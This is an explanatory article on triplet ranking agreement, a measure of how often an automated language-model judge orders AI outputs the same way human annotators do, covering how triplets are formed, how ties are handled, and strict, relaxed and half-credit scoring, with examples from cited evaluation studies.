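# Triplet ranking agreement: measuring how often an automated judge orders outputs as human annotators do

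## What is being measured, and what counts as a triplet

Triplet ranking agreement measures how often an automated judge puts outputs in the same order as human annotators do. An automated judge is a program, today usually a large language model, that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. An output is what a system returns for one input, such as an answer to a question or a translation of a computer program. An evaluator runs the judge on outputs that people have ranked and counts how many pairs the judge puts in the same order.

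### Why evaluators use judges and then check them

Human review is slow and expensive. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired experts to rank long research reports written by six AI systems, three at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, and the experts earned about $31 an hour. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which at that pace takes at least 300 hours. Evaluating a new version of any of these systems would require new reports and more reading by experts.

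This problem is worse for software teams because they test every version they build. Froimovich, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation*, describe it at IBM, where a language model translates programs from COBOL, a business language of the late 1950s, into Java. They found problems with the alternatives to human review. No general method can prove that two programs do the same thing. Running the translated code would require a test environment for every fragment. A reference translation is of limited use because a program can have more than one correct translation. Experts can judge the code well but can't keep up with large, frequent test runs. A language model can, so IBM uses one as a judge, alongside automatic checkers that look for specific faults.

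The judge itself makes mistakes. Froimovich and colleagues found that language models were more error-prone than experts and often lacked knowledge of the IBM software that the COBOL programs depend on. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) note that, in general, a judge's verdict can change with the order of the two answers, their length, or the wording of the instructions. They also warn that if nobody checks the judge, a company is using one unverified model to approve another, and bad verdicts affect its decisions about what to release.

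Evaluators usually have people label a sample, compare the judge with those labels, and let the judge label the rest. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots react when users disagree with them, is typical. Labelling every response by hand was not feasible, so an expert labelled 320 and the researchers checked the judge against those labels.

A figure for agreement "with humans" means little unless the evaluator says who the humans were, because a judge can agree with one group and hardly at all with another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with those of two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for three experts, and between 0.03 and 0.07 for five crowdworkers, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and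 0 means that they have no such relation. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the expert panel predicted them no better than the judge did, so the low correlation is not good evidence that the crowdworkers were careless.

### Scores, comparisons and ties

Suppose two chatbots explain why the sky is blue, giving answers A and B. Under separate scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives each a mark, say 4 out of 5 for A and 3 out of 5 for B. Under direct comparison, the judge sees both answers at once and picks the better one, say A. The two formats can give different results, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats consistency between them as a separate test of a judge. Triplet ranking agreement uses only the order of the answers, which both formats produce.

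A human label is the score, category or rank that a person gives an output, such as a 5 for answer A. Usually several people rate each output. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues describe the standard practice of merging those ratings into one "gold label" per item in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). If three people give A a 5, a 4 and a 3, the merged label might be their average, 4. The human order is the order of the outputs by merged label. Guerdan and colleagues point out that rating criteria often allow more than one valid reading, so a single label can hide reasonable disagreement.

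A tie occurs when two outputs get the same score (for example, 4 for A and 4 for B) or are judged equally good. Ties account for a lot of the disagreement between people. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well on which answer was better.

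Hwang and colleagues show how much the treatment of ties can change the measured agreement. Their experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs when a tie by one expert and a clear preference by the other counted as disagreement. Giving those cases half credit raised agreement to 82.9% on the same rankings.

The more familiar way to check a judge is per-item accuracy, the share of single outputs to which the judge gives the same label or score as the humans. If people give answer A a 4, a judge that gives it a 5 is wrong. This can be a harsh test on a graded scale. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge scoring on a five-level scale matched the experts' score exactly on 66.7% of 135 examples and came within one level on 98.5%.

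Whether a miss by one level matters depends on how the scores are used. Suppose people give A a 4 and B a 3, while the judge gives A a 5 and B a 4. Both of the judge's scores are wrong, so its per-item accuracy is zero, but it has the order right. That's good enough for someone choosing between chatbots, but not for someone who will only publish answers that score at least 4, because the judge has let B through.

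Researchers tend to choose their measure by the format of the verdicts. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which surveyed 24 papers, found mostly rank correlations for graded scores, and accuracy or similar rates for yes-or-no labels and pairwise verdicts. Triplet ranking agreement can be used with graded scores too, because an evaluator can turn them into pairwise verdicts by checking which output in each pair scored higher.

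### Three senses of "triplet"

Researchers use the word "triplet" for at least three different things, and a figure computed on one doesn't carry over to another.

A pair triplet is one input together with two outputs whose order is to be compared. The question about the sky plus answers A and B make one pair triplet. Most preference datasets have this form, with a chosen response and a rejected response for each prompt (an input to a language model). Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested judges on eight such benchmarks and describe all of them as triplets of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. A pair triplet contains only one comparison, because only the two outputs are ranked. In this kind of data, sometimes a person chose the response and sometimes GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did, so it is worth checking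 which.

A three-output triplet is three outputs for the same input. If we add an answer C to the blue sky example, there are three pairs to compare: A with B, A with C, and B with C. Hwang and colleagues had experts give the three reports for each question gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. They then split each ranking into its three pairs, which turned 200 questions into 600 pairwise judgments.

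Three-output triplets can also be built without human ranking. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) does this by deliberately making outputs worse. In one example, the best summary of a COBOL program is correct, the middle one drifts into general remarks about COBOL, and the worst misdescribes what the program does. A good judge should score them in that order. Agreement is counted the same way as with human rankings, and the method is much cheaper. But the result measures agreement with the order set by the procedure that produced the outputs. If that procedure makes a summary worse in a way readers wouldn't mind, a judge that agrees with the readers will get a lower score.

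An anchor triplet is a reference item and two others, where the question is which of the two is closer to the reference. Psychologists have used this format to study how people organise concepts. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), for instance, each participant answered 200 questions about which of two words was more similar in meaning to a third. Ahmad, Shakeel and colleagues (2019) explain in *Efficient Data Analytics on Augmented Similarity Triplets* that the format is appealing because most people would struggle to put a number on how similar a van is to a car, but can easily say whether a car is more like a van or a banana.

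Ahmad and colleagues call the reference item the "anchor". They also describe two related formats, in which people name the odd one out of three items or the most central one. Either answer implies two anchor triplets. For example, if the banana is the odd one out of a car, a van and a banana, then the car is closer to the van than to the banana, and the van is closer to the car than to the banana.

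Automated judges can do this task too. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares automated and human judgements of how similar the plots and themes are in triplets of stories. The best automated method agreed with people 82% of the time. Because the task was to recognise similar stories, this result is little evidence of whether the same method could pick the better story. Triplet ranking agreement is about picking the better output, so it scores pair triplets and three-output triplets and leaves out anchor triplets.

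The older term "triplet accuracy" comes from work on anchor triplets. Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks capture the similarities that people see. They showed participants a grid of nine photographs and asked them to pick, in order, the two of the outer eight that were most like the one in the centre. Each answer yields 13 anchor triplets, because the first choice ranks above the second choice and the six unchosen photographs, and the second choice ranks above the same six.

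A network represents each photograph as a list of numbers, so Roads and Love could measure the distance between any two photographs. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets in which the centre photograph lies nearer to the one people chose. The best networks scored 75.2% on the full set of 50,000 images, compared with 80.7% for a model that Roads and Love had fitted to the human choices. They did not expect any model to reach 100%, because people differ over what looks similar. The slightly earlier *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019) also reports accuracy as the fraction of triplets that an algorithm predicts correctly.

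Roads and Love had little reason to worry about ties, because distances between long lists of numbers are almost never exactly equal. But a language model that scores answers from 1 to 5 produces ties constantly, and whoever is checking the judge has to decide how to handle them.

### The name, and a definition

Nobody seems to have published a measure under the exact name "triplet ranking agreement", and some similar terms mean something else. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2024), each triplet is three language models that judge one another to identify the weakest. *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) has a "triplet preference" task in which automated judges choose between an early and a final version of an image. The agreement it reports is between one judge and another, with no human ordering involved.

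Other papers report much the same count under different names. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, calls it "direction agreement". The judge's scores favored the same output as the human in 72.4% of 2,990 cases where the person had a clear preference. Fandina and colleagues call their version an "alignment score". Because the terms vary, anyone who quotes a figure should state what the pairs were, who ordered them and how ties counted.

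Triplet ranking agreement can be defined as the share of human-ordered pairs in which the judge's order agrees with the human order. A human-ordered pair is two outputs for the same input, one of which humans ranked above the other. Pairs that people tied are excluded. The two main versions differ in how they treat ties by the judge. Strict agreement counts a pair only if the judge places the human-preferred output higher, while relaxed agreement also counts pairs the judge tied.

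Suppose people prefer A in the earlier example of two answers about the sky. If the judge gives A a 4 and B a 2, the pair counts as agreement under both the strict and relaxed versions. If the judge gives both answers a 4, the pair counts only under the relaxed version. If the judge gives A a 3 and B a 4, the pair counts under neither.

A judge can look excellent or useless depending on which of the two versions is used. Girrbach and colleagues had Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, score chosen and rejected responses separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Its strict agreement was 50.1% and its relaxed agreement was 92.6%. (The preferences came from GPT-4, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.) The difference is entirely due to ties, since the model gave both responses the same score in about 42% of pairs. It ordered only about 7% of pairs backwards. The model therefore failed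 to pick out the preferred response in about half the pairs, which a reader could not tell from the relaxed figure alone.

Fandina and colleagues count only strict agreement, because a judge that gave every output a 4 would score 100% on relaxed agreement and 0% on strict agreement.

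## Forming the triplets and collecting the two orderings

Triplet ranking agreement requires two orderings of the same outputs, one from people and one from the judge. Before collecting either, the evaluator has to pick the inputs and outputs, and decide what to ask people and what to do when they disagree. These choices can matter more than the choice of judge. Hwang and colleagues tried six judge set-ups on the same research reports, and agreement with the experts ranged only from 51.5% to 57.1%. It ranged from 43.4% to 83.7% when they kept one judge and changed which systems' reports they compared.

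### Choosing the inputs

The inputs should resemble the ones the judge will process in use, because a judge that orders summaries of short programs well may fail on summaries of long ones. A random sample of real requests is the safest default. Evaluators often depart from it to get cleaner data, which can make the judge look better than it is.

Fandina and colleagues did this for a task in which a model writes COBOL from a plain-English instruction. They started with 4,208 passages of code from an IBM client's application. A language model wrote an instruction for each passage, and two model-based judges scored how well the code and the instruction matched. Fandina and colleagues then sampled 300 of the passages that got the top score from both judges. This filter makes sense because their method needs a first output that is clearly good. But it probably also removes the muddled code on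 which a judge is most likely to make mistakes, so agreement on ordinary programs could be lower.

An evaluator should also set aside some inputs that nobody uses to improve the judge. In another task, Fandina and colleagues studied the errors three judges made on a set of program summaries, rewrote their instructions, and retested the judges on the same set. Two of the three improved, but some of that gain could be specific to those summaries.

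Annotators have to understand the inputs, and how deeply they understand them can change the result. In two small follow-up studies, Hwang and colleagues had experts rank reports, first on questions near their own field and then on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. The judge agreed with the experts on 65.0% of 60 pairs in the first study and 57.3% of 75 pairs in the second. Hwang and colleagues take this to mean that the judge is closer to a generally informed reader than to a specialist. The evidence is weak because the samples are small and one of the six systems differed between the studies. Still, an evaluator should recruit the kind of reader whose order the judge is supposed to reproduce, who may not be the most expert reader available.

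### Choosing the outputs

Most evaluators take outputs from the systems they want to compare. These outputs contain the systems' real mistakes, but the evaluator can't control how much the outputs differ in quality. Hwang and colleagues showed how much these differences matter by using the experts' overall ranking to choose subsets of their six systems, then recalculating agreement for each subset.

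| Systems whose reports are compared | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 1st and 2nd | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Ranked 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Ranked 1st, 3rd and 6th | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Ranked 1st and 6th | 73.1% | 83.7% |

These figures are based on three possible verdicts for each pair (one report is better, the other is better, or they tie), so 43.4% is not necessarily worse than guessing. They also aren't comparable with strict agreement, which leaves out the pairs that people tied. Still, the judge agreed with the experts nearly twice as often when comparing reports from the best and worst systems as when comparing reports from the top two.

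A model of the kind the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927 explains why large gaps make agreement easy. Suppose every output has a true quality, and the judge's score equals that quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge puts two outputs in the wrong order only when the errors outweigh the true difference. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2. The probability of the correct order is then Φ(d/√2), where d is the true difference in quality and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 64% for a difference of half a point, 76% for one point, 92% for two and 98% for three. The judge is equally noisy in all four cases, so a reported agreement of 98% may be due to easy pairs rather than a good judge.

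The right quality gap between outputs depends on what the judge is for. A team that will use the judge to compare this month's version of a chatbot with last month's needs to test it on outputs that are close in quality, but wide gaps are enough if the judge only has to catch broken outputs. If the judge will do both jobs, the evaluator should report agreement separately for each, because an average over easy and hard pairs mostly reflects how many of each the evaluator included.

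The way reports are presented can also affect agreement. Hwang and colleagues put all the reports into the same format so that each system's style wouldn't influence the experts. The experts then ranked one system, Elicit, fifth out of six, while the judge ranked it second. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the reformatting partly caused this gap, because it departed from how Elicit normally presents its reports. Leaving Elicit out raised the judge's agreement with the experts from 51.6% to 58.9%, so the formatting may explain some of the judge's apparent errors.

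### Asking people for scores or comparisons

An evaluator can ask people to score each output or to say which of two outputs is better. Scoring ten outputs takes only ten judgments, while comparing every pair takes 45. Scores also show the size and direction of a difference, and can be used to check per-item accuracy. The case for comparisons is that people find them easier and make them more consistently.

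Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested both methods on legal work. For each of 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, they prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys then supplied 1,530 pairwise preferences and 1,539 scores based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that add or subtract points.

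The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 versus 0.150. They also took less than half the time. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when language models did the grading.

Individual comparisons matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores and 50% for chance. The high correlation of 0.908 comes from combining many comparisons. There were 51 per task, or 17 for each pair of quality levels if the researchers spread them evenly. If each comparison were independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. An evaluator who collects only one comparison per pair should expect a much less reliable human order than the correlation suggests.

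This result is a good reason to collect at least some comparisons alongside scores and check whether the two give the same order. It doesn't show that scoring always fails. The rubrics might have rewarded content that all three versions of a document shared, and Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these rubrics and this way of varying quality.

People and the judge should answer the same question, whichever format they use. Hwang and colleagues' judge averages four separate measures, including coverage, which is how much of the necessary content a report contains. In the study with questions near the experts' fields, the order given by the coverage scores agreed with the experts' overall preferences on 25.0% of pairs. When the same experts rated coverage specifically, agreement rose to 58.3%. The judge's coverage scores were the same in both comparisons, but the experts' overall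 preferences also depended on other things, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how well the judge measures coverage.

### Turning people's answers into ordered pairs

When several people label the same outputs, averaging their scores and taking a majority vote can give opposite orders. Suppose three people score answer A 5, 3 and 3, and answer B 2, 4 and 4, in that order. A has the higher average (3.67 against 3.33), but two of the three people prefer B. Averaging lets one strong opinion outweigh two mild ones, which is reasonable if everyone uses the scale the same way but misleading if one person gives extreme scores.

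A majority vote avoids that problem but can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no ranking matches all three majorities. The evaluator has to drop the triplet or accept that the answers have no majority order.

A stricter option is to keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) did this with MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared, and kept 1,132 of 1,814 pairs. In Hwang and colleagues' data, restricting the comparison to cases where the experts agreed raised the judge's agreement from 51.6% to 62.4%. Unanimous labels are more trustworthy, but the pairs that get them also tend to be easier,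 so the higher figure reflects how the judge does on clear cases and doesn't show that it is better than it first appeared.

In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) showed education experts three comments on the same piece of student work and asked which was the odd one out. With essays, for instance, they asked which comment differed most in what it told the student to change, regardless of tone or length. The experts gave 640 answers about comments on mathematical reasoning and 458 about essay feedback. To preserve disagreement among the experts, Nam and colleagues kept the full split of answers for each triplet. If seven experts out of ten picked comment A and three picked B, they recorded 70% and 30%. They compared this split with the one they got by asking the judge five times.

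Odd-one-out answers show which comment is most different, not which is best, so they can't supply the human order for triplet ranking agreement. But an evaluator could easily reuse another part of the design, in which the experts rated how hard each choice was. On the mathematical comments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched the experts' most common answer in 70.6% of the easy triplets and 44.1% of the hard ones, compared with about 33% for guessing. With difficulty ratings, an evaluator can separate easy pairs from hard ones even when people have only ranked the outputs, not scored them.

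#### Ties and minimum margins

Some evaluators let annotators call a tie, while others make them choose. A forced choice produces more ordered pairs, but when an annotator sees no difference, the answer is close to random, and no judge can match random answers more than half the time on average. Suppose annotators see no difference in a fifth of the pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 90% of the rest. Its overall agreement will be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. If annotators can call ties and the evaluator leaves those pairs out, agreement will be 90%.

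For measuring order, it is better to leave out pairs that human annotators tied, since there is no human order to agree with. However, this means a judge is not penalized for rating two answers very differently when people consider them equally good, even though such ratings could lead a team to prefer one system for no reason. Evaluators should therefore report how many pairs they left out and check how the judge rated them.

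With numerical scores, an evaluator can also set a minimum human margin, the smallest difference between two human scores that counts as an order. In the example above, A's average score was a third of a point higher than B's. If one of the three people had given A one point less, the two answers would have tied. A minimum margin of one point would exclude pairs like this.

Raising the margin usually raises agreement because it removes pairs that people may have put in the wrong order, which makes the test fairer, and pairs that are hard to order, which makes it easier. A single percentage doesn't separate these two effects, so it is best to report agreement at several margins, with the number of pairs left at each. If agreement hardly changes as the margin shrinks, the judge can order close pairs. If it drops sharply, either the judge can't or the human labels for those pairs are unreliable.

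The margin should come from the human scores. An evaluator who drops the pairs that the judge scored closely measures agreement only on pairs where the judge's scores clearly differ. That can be useful if people will review all the dropped pairs, but it doesn't measure how the judge orders outputs in general.

#### Splitting a ranking of three outputs

Hwang and colleagues split three-way rankings into pairs. This is efficient because an expert who has spent 45 minutes reading three reports supplies three comparisons instead of one. If two reports tie for second place, the ranking yields two ordered pairs and one tied pair.

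The best and worst outputs are easier to order than either neighbouring pair, though, because the gap between them is the sum of the other two gaps. Suppose, in the simple model above, that A is one point better than B and B is one point better than C. The judge gets each neighbouring pair right 76% of the time and the outer pair right 92% of the time, for an average of 81%. An evaluator who included only neighbouring pairs would report 76% for the same judge. Splitting every ranking into all its pairs therefore makes the test somewhat easier. The effect is larger for longer rankings, which contain more pairs of outputs that are far apart.

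The pairs in a triplet also overlap, since each report appears in two of them. If the judge badly misreads report A, it may get both of A's pairs wrong, so 600 pairs from 200 rankings carry less information than 600 independent pairs would.

### Making outputs worse on purpose

Making outputs worse on purpose saves most of the human labelling and lets the evaluator control the size of the quality gap. Yang and colleagues had a further reason to build quality differences into their legal documents. Using either scores or comparisons to define the correct order would have favoured one of the two methods they were testing. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of creating the differences and judged that varying the prompt realistically reflected how junior lawyers' work varies.

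REFINE, a framework by Fandina and colleagues, creates three levels of quality in different ways for different programming tasks. For translation from COBOL to Java, it used three versions of Meta's Llama 3 model, with 70 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Smaller models tend to translate less accurately, and their mistakes are ones that models actually make. For code written from instructions, a model inserted two errors into a correct program to make the middle version, then changed half the names in that version to make the worst one.

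For summaries of programs, REFINE copies the start of a good summary and then continues it with a method that favours less likely words. Copying more gives a better summary. In the first round, the middle summary kept the first 70% of the good one and the worst kept 40%. In the second round, they kept 80% and 60%, which made the three summaries harder to tell apart.

Damaging an output doesn't guarantee that it will rank where intended. Fandina and colleagues therefore had language models score every output from 0 to 100 on how good it was for its input, and again on how well the input could be recovered from it. They averaged the two scores and discarded triplets whose averages didn't follow the intended order. This left 174 of 241 triplets for translation, 234 of 300 for generated code, and only 147 of 285 for summaries in the first round.

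No person confirmed the order of the triplets that remained after filtering, and some of the models used to filter them were also tested as judges. For the summaries, the filtering models were Llama 3 405B and Mistral Medium. Both were among the three best judges, out of 12 combinations of model and prompt. A model is likely to do well on a test if it has helped remove the cases it disagrees with. This can't fully explain the results, because DeepSeek V3 did about as well without taking part in the filtering. Still, an evaluator who uses a model to filter triplets should not include it among the judges being compared.

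The filter also let through triplets in which two averages were equal, but the test requires a strictly higher score for the better output. A judge could therefore lose a point for giving the same score to two outputs that the checking models also scored equally on average.

In REFINE's first round of summaries, the checking models' average score fell by 11.8 points from the best version to the middle one, and by 18.4 points from the middle one to the worst. The gaps were smaller in the second round, at 7.3 and 13.0 points, and the three judges that had done best in the first round all scored lower. Fandina and colleagues vary the gaps deliberately, using coarse ones to eliminate weak judges and finer ones to choose among those that remain.

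#### An example from speech recognition

In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined deliberately damaged transcripts with human labels. They trained a small language model as a judge to score speech transcripts by how far the errors change the situation the speaker was describing. They tested it on 30 correct transcripts, each with 11 faulty variants.

Every variant uses some combination of the same four edits. Two are harmless, a repeated word and an "uh". A third, moderate edit changes what the listener understands but not what should happen, and a fourth, serious edit changes what should happen. In a message about a draft report, for instance, the moderate edit changes "the figures" to "most of the figures", and the serious one turns an instruction not to send the draft before approval into permission to send it. Most of the moderate and serious edits came from real speech-recognition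 errors, while the harmless ones were all artificial.

Two PhD students labelled the severity of all 120 edits and agreed on 108. For the other 12, a model's earlier label served as the deciding vote. Lu and colleagues derived the order of the variants from the severity labels, so nobody ranked the variants directly. They ranked one variant below another if it had a greater number of serious edits, broke ties by the number of moderate edits, and broke any remaining ties by the number of harmless edits. Each transcript's 11 variants form 55 pairs, so the 30 transcripts give 1,650 pairs. Three of these pairs remained tied, which left 1,647 strict comparisons.

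The judge agreed with the rule on 84.07% of comparisons, averaged over the 30 transcripts. The size of the built-in difference had a large effect:

| What separates the two variants | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serious edits | 870 | 91.15% |
| Number of moderate edits | 471 | 83.44% |
| Number of harmless edits | 306 | 65.03% |

More than half the comparisons were of the easiest kind. If the three kinds had been equally common, agreement would have been about 80%. If Lu and colleagues had tested only serious edits, they could have reported 91%. The design of the variants determined how common each kind was, so overall agreement depends on that design as much as on the judge.

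The 65% is also hard to interpret. The rule ranks a transcript with two harmless edits below one with a single harmless edit, but the annotators said only that each edit was harmless, not that two were worse than one. A judge that ignores a second "uh" violates the rule, but it may well be doing what a human reader would.

The choice of transcripts is a more serious problem. Lu and colleagues began with 35 and, after seeing the judge's scores, kept the 30 that most clearly separated variants with serious edits from variants with moderate ones. They disclose this and say the results apply only to the selected set. Agreement on new transcripts would probably be lower. An evaluator should finalize the inputs before looking at any of the judge's scores.

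Damaged outputs can also give a judge a shortcut. In REFINE's published example, the middle summary contains garbled words as well as irrelevant remarks about COBOL. A judge could mark it down for bad English without checking whether it describes the program correctly. Summaries from a modern model are usually fluent even when they're wrong, so spotting bad English wouldn't help much in practice. A judge that can't spot large planted faults is unlikely to spot subtle natural ones, so deliberate damage is a good way to reject judges, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that a judge is reliable. To estimate how often a judge will agree with people in practice, an evaluator still needs real outputs that people have ordered.

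### Getting the judge's order

The judge's order can come from scoring each output separately or from comparing outputs directly. Separate scoring takes fewer calls to the judge when there are many outputs. The 11 variants of one SITAR transcript need 11 scores, but comparing every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first position, would take 110 calls. Separate scores also always produce a consistent ranking, although it may contain many ties.

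#### Using the average of the judge's possible scores

Before a language model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or number, and the usual practice is to take the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 5, and gives answer B a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the answers tie. But the average score, weighted by probability, is 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B. The averages rank A above B, and that ordering is lost if only the most likely score is used.

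Wang and colleagues compared these two methods using four language models, several ways of asking for a verdict, and two benchmarks, MT-Bench and RewardBench. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The average score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately, without first writing an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Ties count as half correct in these figures.

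Almost all of this gain seems to come from breaking ties. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama's most likely scores tied in 35% of pairs. In those pairs, the average score was higher for the preferred response 69% of the time, compared with the 50% earned by giving ties half credit. That 19-point difference, over 35% of pairs, accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. For GPT-4o, which tied in 17% of pairs and got 72% of them right after averaging, the same calculation gives 3.7 of the 4.0 points. The averages therefore mostly showed preferences that the whole-number scores didn't capture, and didn't often reverse a judge's ordering.

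Using a finer scale did not reduce ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores. They tied in 20% of pairs with 99 possible scores, slightly more than with nine. Taking the probability-weighted average instead, and rounding it to the nearest whole number on the 99-point scale, cut ties to 3%, so the model's probabilities contained finer distinctions than its most likely scores showed.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score can also hide these distinctions. After explaining, the judge tends to put nearly all the probability on one score, so the average is almost the same as the most likely score. Wang and colleagues found that averaged scores gave better results without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% with an explanation to 79.3% without one. The models tested date from 2024, so an evaluator should check whether the same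 holds for a newer judge. If the judge's provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, asking for a score several times and averaging the answers is a rough alternative.

The judge's average scores almost never tie exactly, so the judge will miss nearly all human ties if the evaluator has kept them. Hwang and colleagues treated two of the judge's scores as tied if they differed by less than a threshold, which they chose so that the judge tied about as often as the experts did. This lets the judge match human ties, but doesn't ensure that it ties on the same pairs. If the evaluator has left out human ties, a threshold is unnecessary and would only turn some of the judge's correct orderings into ties, which strict agreement counts as failures.

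#### Comparing outputs directly

A judge that compares two outputs directly can notice differences it would miss when seeing them one at a time, but whether this helps depends on the judge. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o did better on RewardBench when choosing between two responses (90.5%) than when scoring them separately (88.0%). Prometheus 2 7B, a small model built for judging, did much worse when choosing directly. With no explanation, it picked the human-preferred answer on MT-Bench with an accuracy of 33.4%, compared with 81.6% using separate scores. Having it explain first raised the accuracy of its direct choices to 75.4%. Showing it both answers and having it score each one raised accuracy further, to 80.9%, even without an explanation. Wang and colleagues think direct comparison needs a more capable model because the judge has to use two answers at once.

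The benefit also depends on what the judge is measuring. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how comforting or challenging replies to people seeking personal advice were, and how well they helped the person face reality and make their own decision. Two language models judged six replies to each of 300 situations, once by scoring each reply separately and once by saying how it differed from a human-written reply, for instance whether it was harsher or warmer.

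The two judges agreed on the order of 74.6% of pairs with separate scores and 87.7% with relative judgements. Agreement with people matters more, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. Relative judgements had a smaller advantage on this test, matching the majority of human raters 73% of the time, compared with 63% to 69% for separate scores. An evaluator who looked only at consistency between judges would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

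The case for relative judgements was weaker for the general quality of advice, because separate scores were already fairly consistent. The two judges' separate quality scores correlated at 0.59 for replies from the same model and 0.78 across models, compared with 0.36 for their separate scores of how comforting or reality-focused a reply was. This is probably because "good advice" is a familiar idea with a fairly stable scale, whereas a judge without a human reply for comparison has no obvious standard for how challenging a reply must be to earn a particular score.

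Kumar and colleagues also found that requiring a minimum margin doesn't make unreliable scores reliable. To build training data, they selected pairs in which one judge found one reply clearly closer to the human reply than the other. The second judge confirmed the order in 87% to 90% of pairs when the first had used relative judgements, but in only 47% to 53%, no better than chance, when the first had used separate scores. This may be because the largest differences between noisy scores often contain the largest errors.

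Nam and colleagues likewise found that language models matched the experts better when they picked the odd one out of three comments than when they scored the similarity of each pair. Together with the legal results, this makes comparison the better starting point when the quality is subtle and the judge is capable. But the evaluator should test the judge in the format the judge will later use. If a company plans to have a judge score millions of answers one at a time, it should test those scores, because they may put the answers in a different order than the same judge's direct comparisons do.

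## Scoring agreement under strict and relaxed inequalities

Of the N pairs that humans ordered, let R be the number where the judge scored the human-preferred output higher, T the number where it scored both the same, and W the number where it scored the human-preferred output lower. T can include ties the evaluator creates, for instance by recording a tie when swapping the order of the two outputs changes the judge's verdict.

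Suppose people have ordered 100 pairs, and the judge gets 60 right, ties 28 and reverses 12. The main measures differ only in how they treat the 28 ties.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | R / N | 60% |
| Relaxed agreement | (R + T) / N | 88% |
| Half-credit agreement | (R + T/2) / N | 74% |
| Agreement with ties excluded | R / (R + W) | 83.3% |

The other measures can be calculated from the strict and relaxed figures. The relaxed figure minus the strict figure is the share of ties, 100% minus the relaxed figure is the share of reversals, and half-credit agreement is the average of the two figures. If strict agreement is 60% and relaxed agreement is 88%, ties make up 28% and reversals 12%. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, Llama 70B had strict agreement of 50.1% and relaxed agreement of 92.6%, which gives half-credit agreement of about 71% and agreement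 with ties excluded of about 87%. One figure isn't enough for these calculations, so an evaluator should publish at least two, or the counts of correct orderings, ties and reversals.

The right measure depends on what happens when the judge ties. If a team needs the judge to pick one of two answers, a tie is a failure, so strict agreement suits the task. If the team only rejects a new version of a chatbot when the judge scores it below the old one, a tie doesn't get a good new version rejected, so relaxed agreement suits the task better. Agreement with ties excluded shows how far to trust the judge when it picks a winner, but it needs to be reported with the share of pairs on which that happens, here 72%. Half-credit agreement is the expected strict agreement if each tie were settled by a coin toss.

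### How ties can inflate a score

Three of the four measures can improve without the judge getting any better. Making the scale coarser can raise relaxed agreement but never lower it. Rounding scores from a 100-point scale to a five-point scale can turn a reversal into a tie, which raises agreement, or a correct order into a tie, which leaves it unchanged, but it cannot turn a correct order into a reversal.

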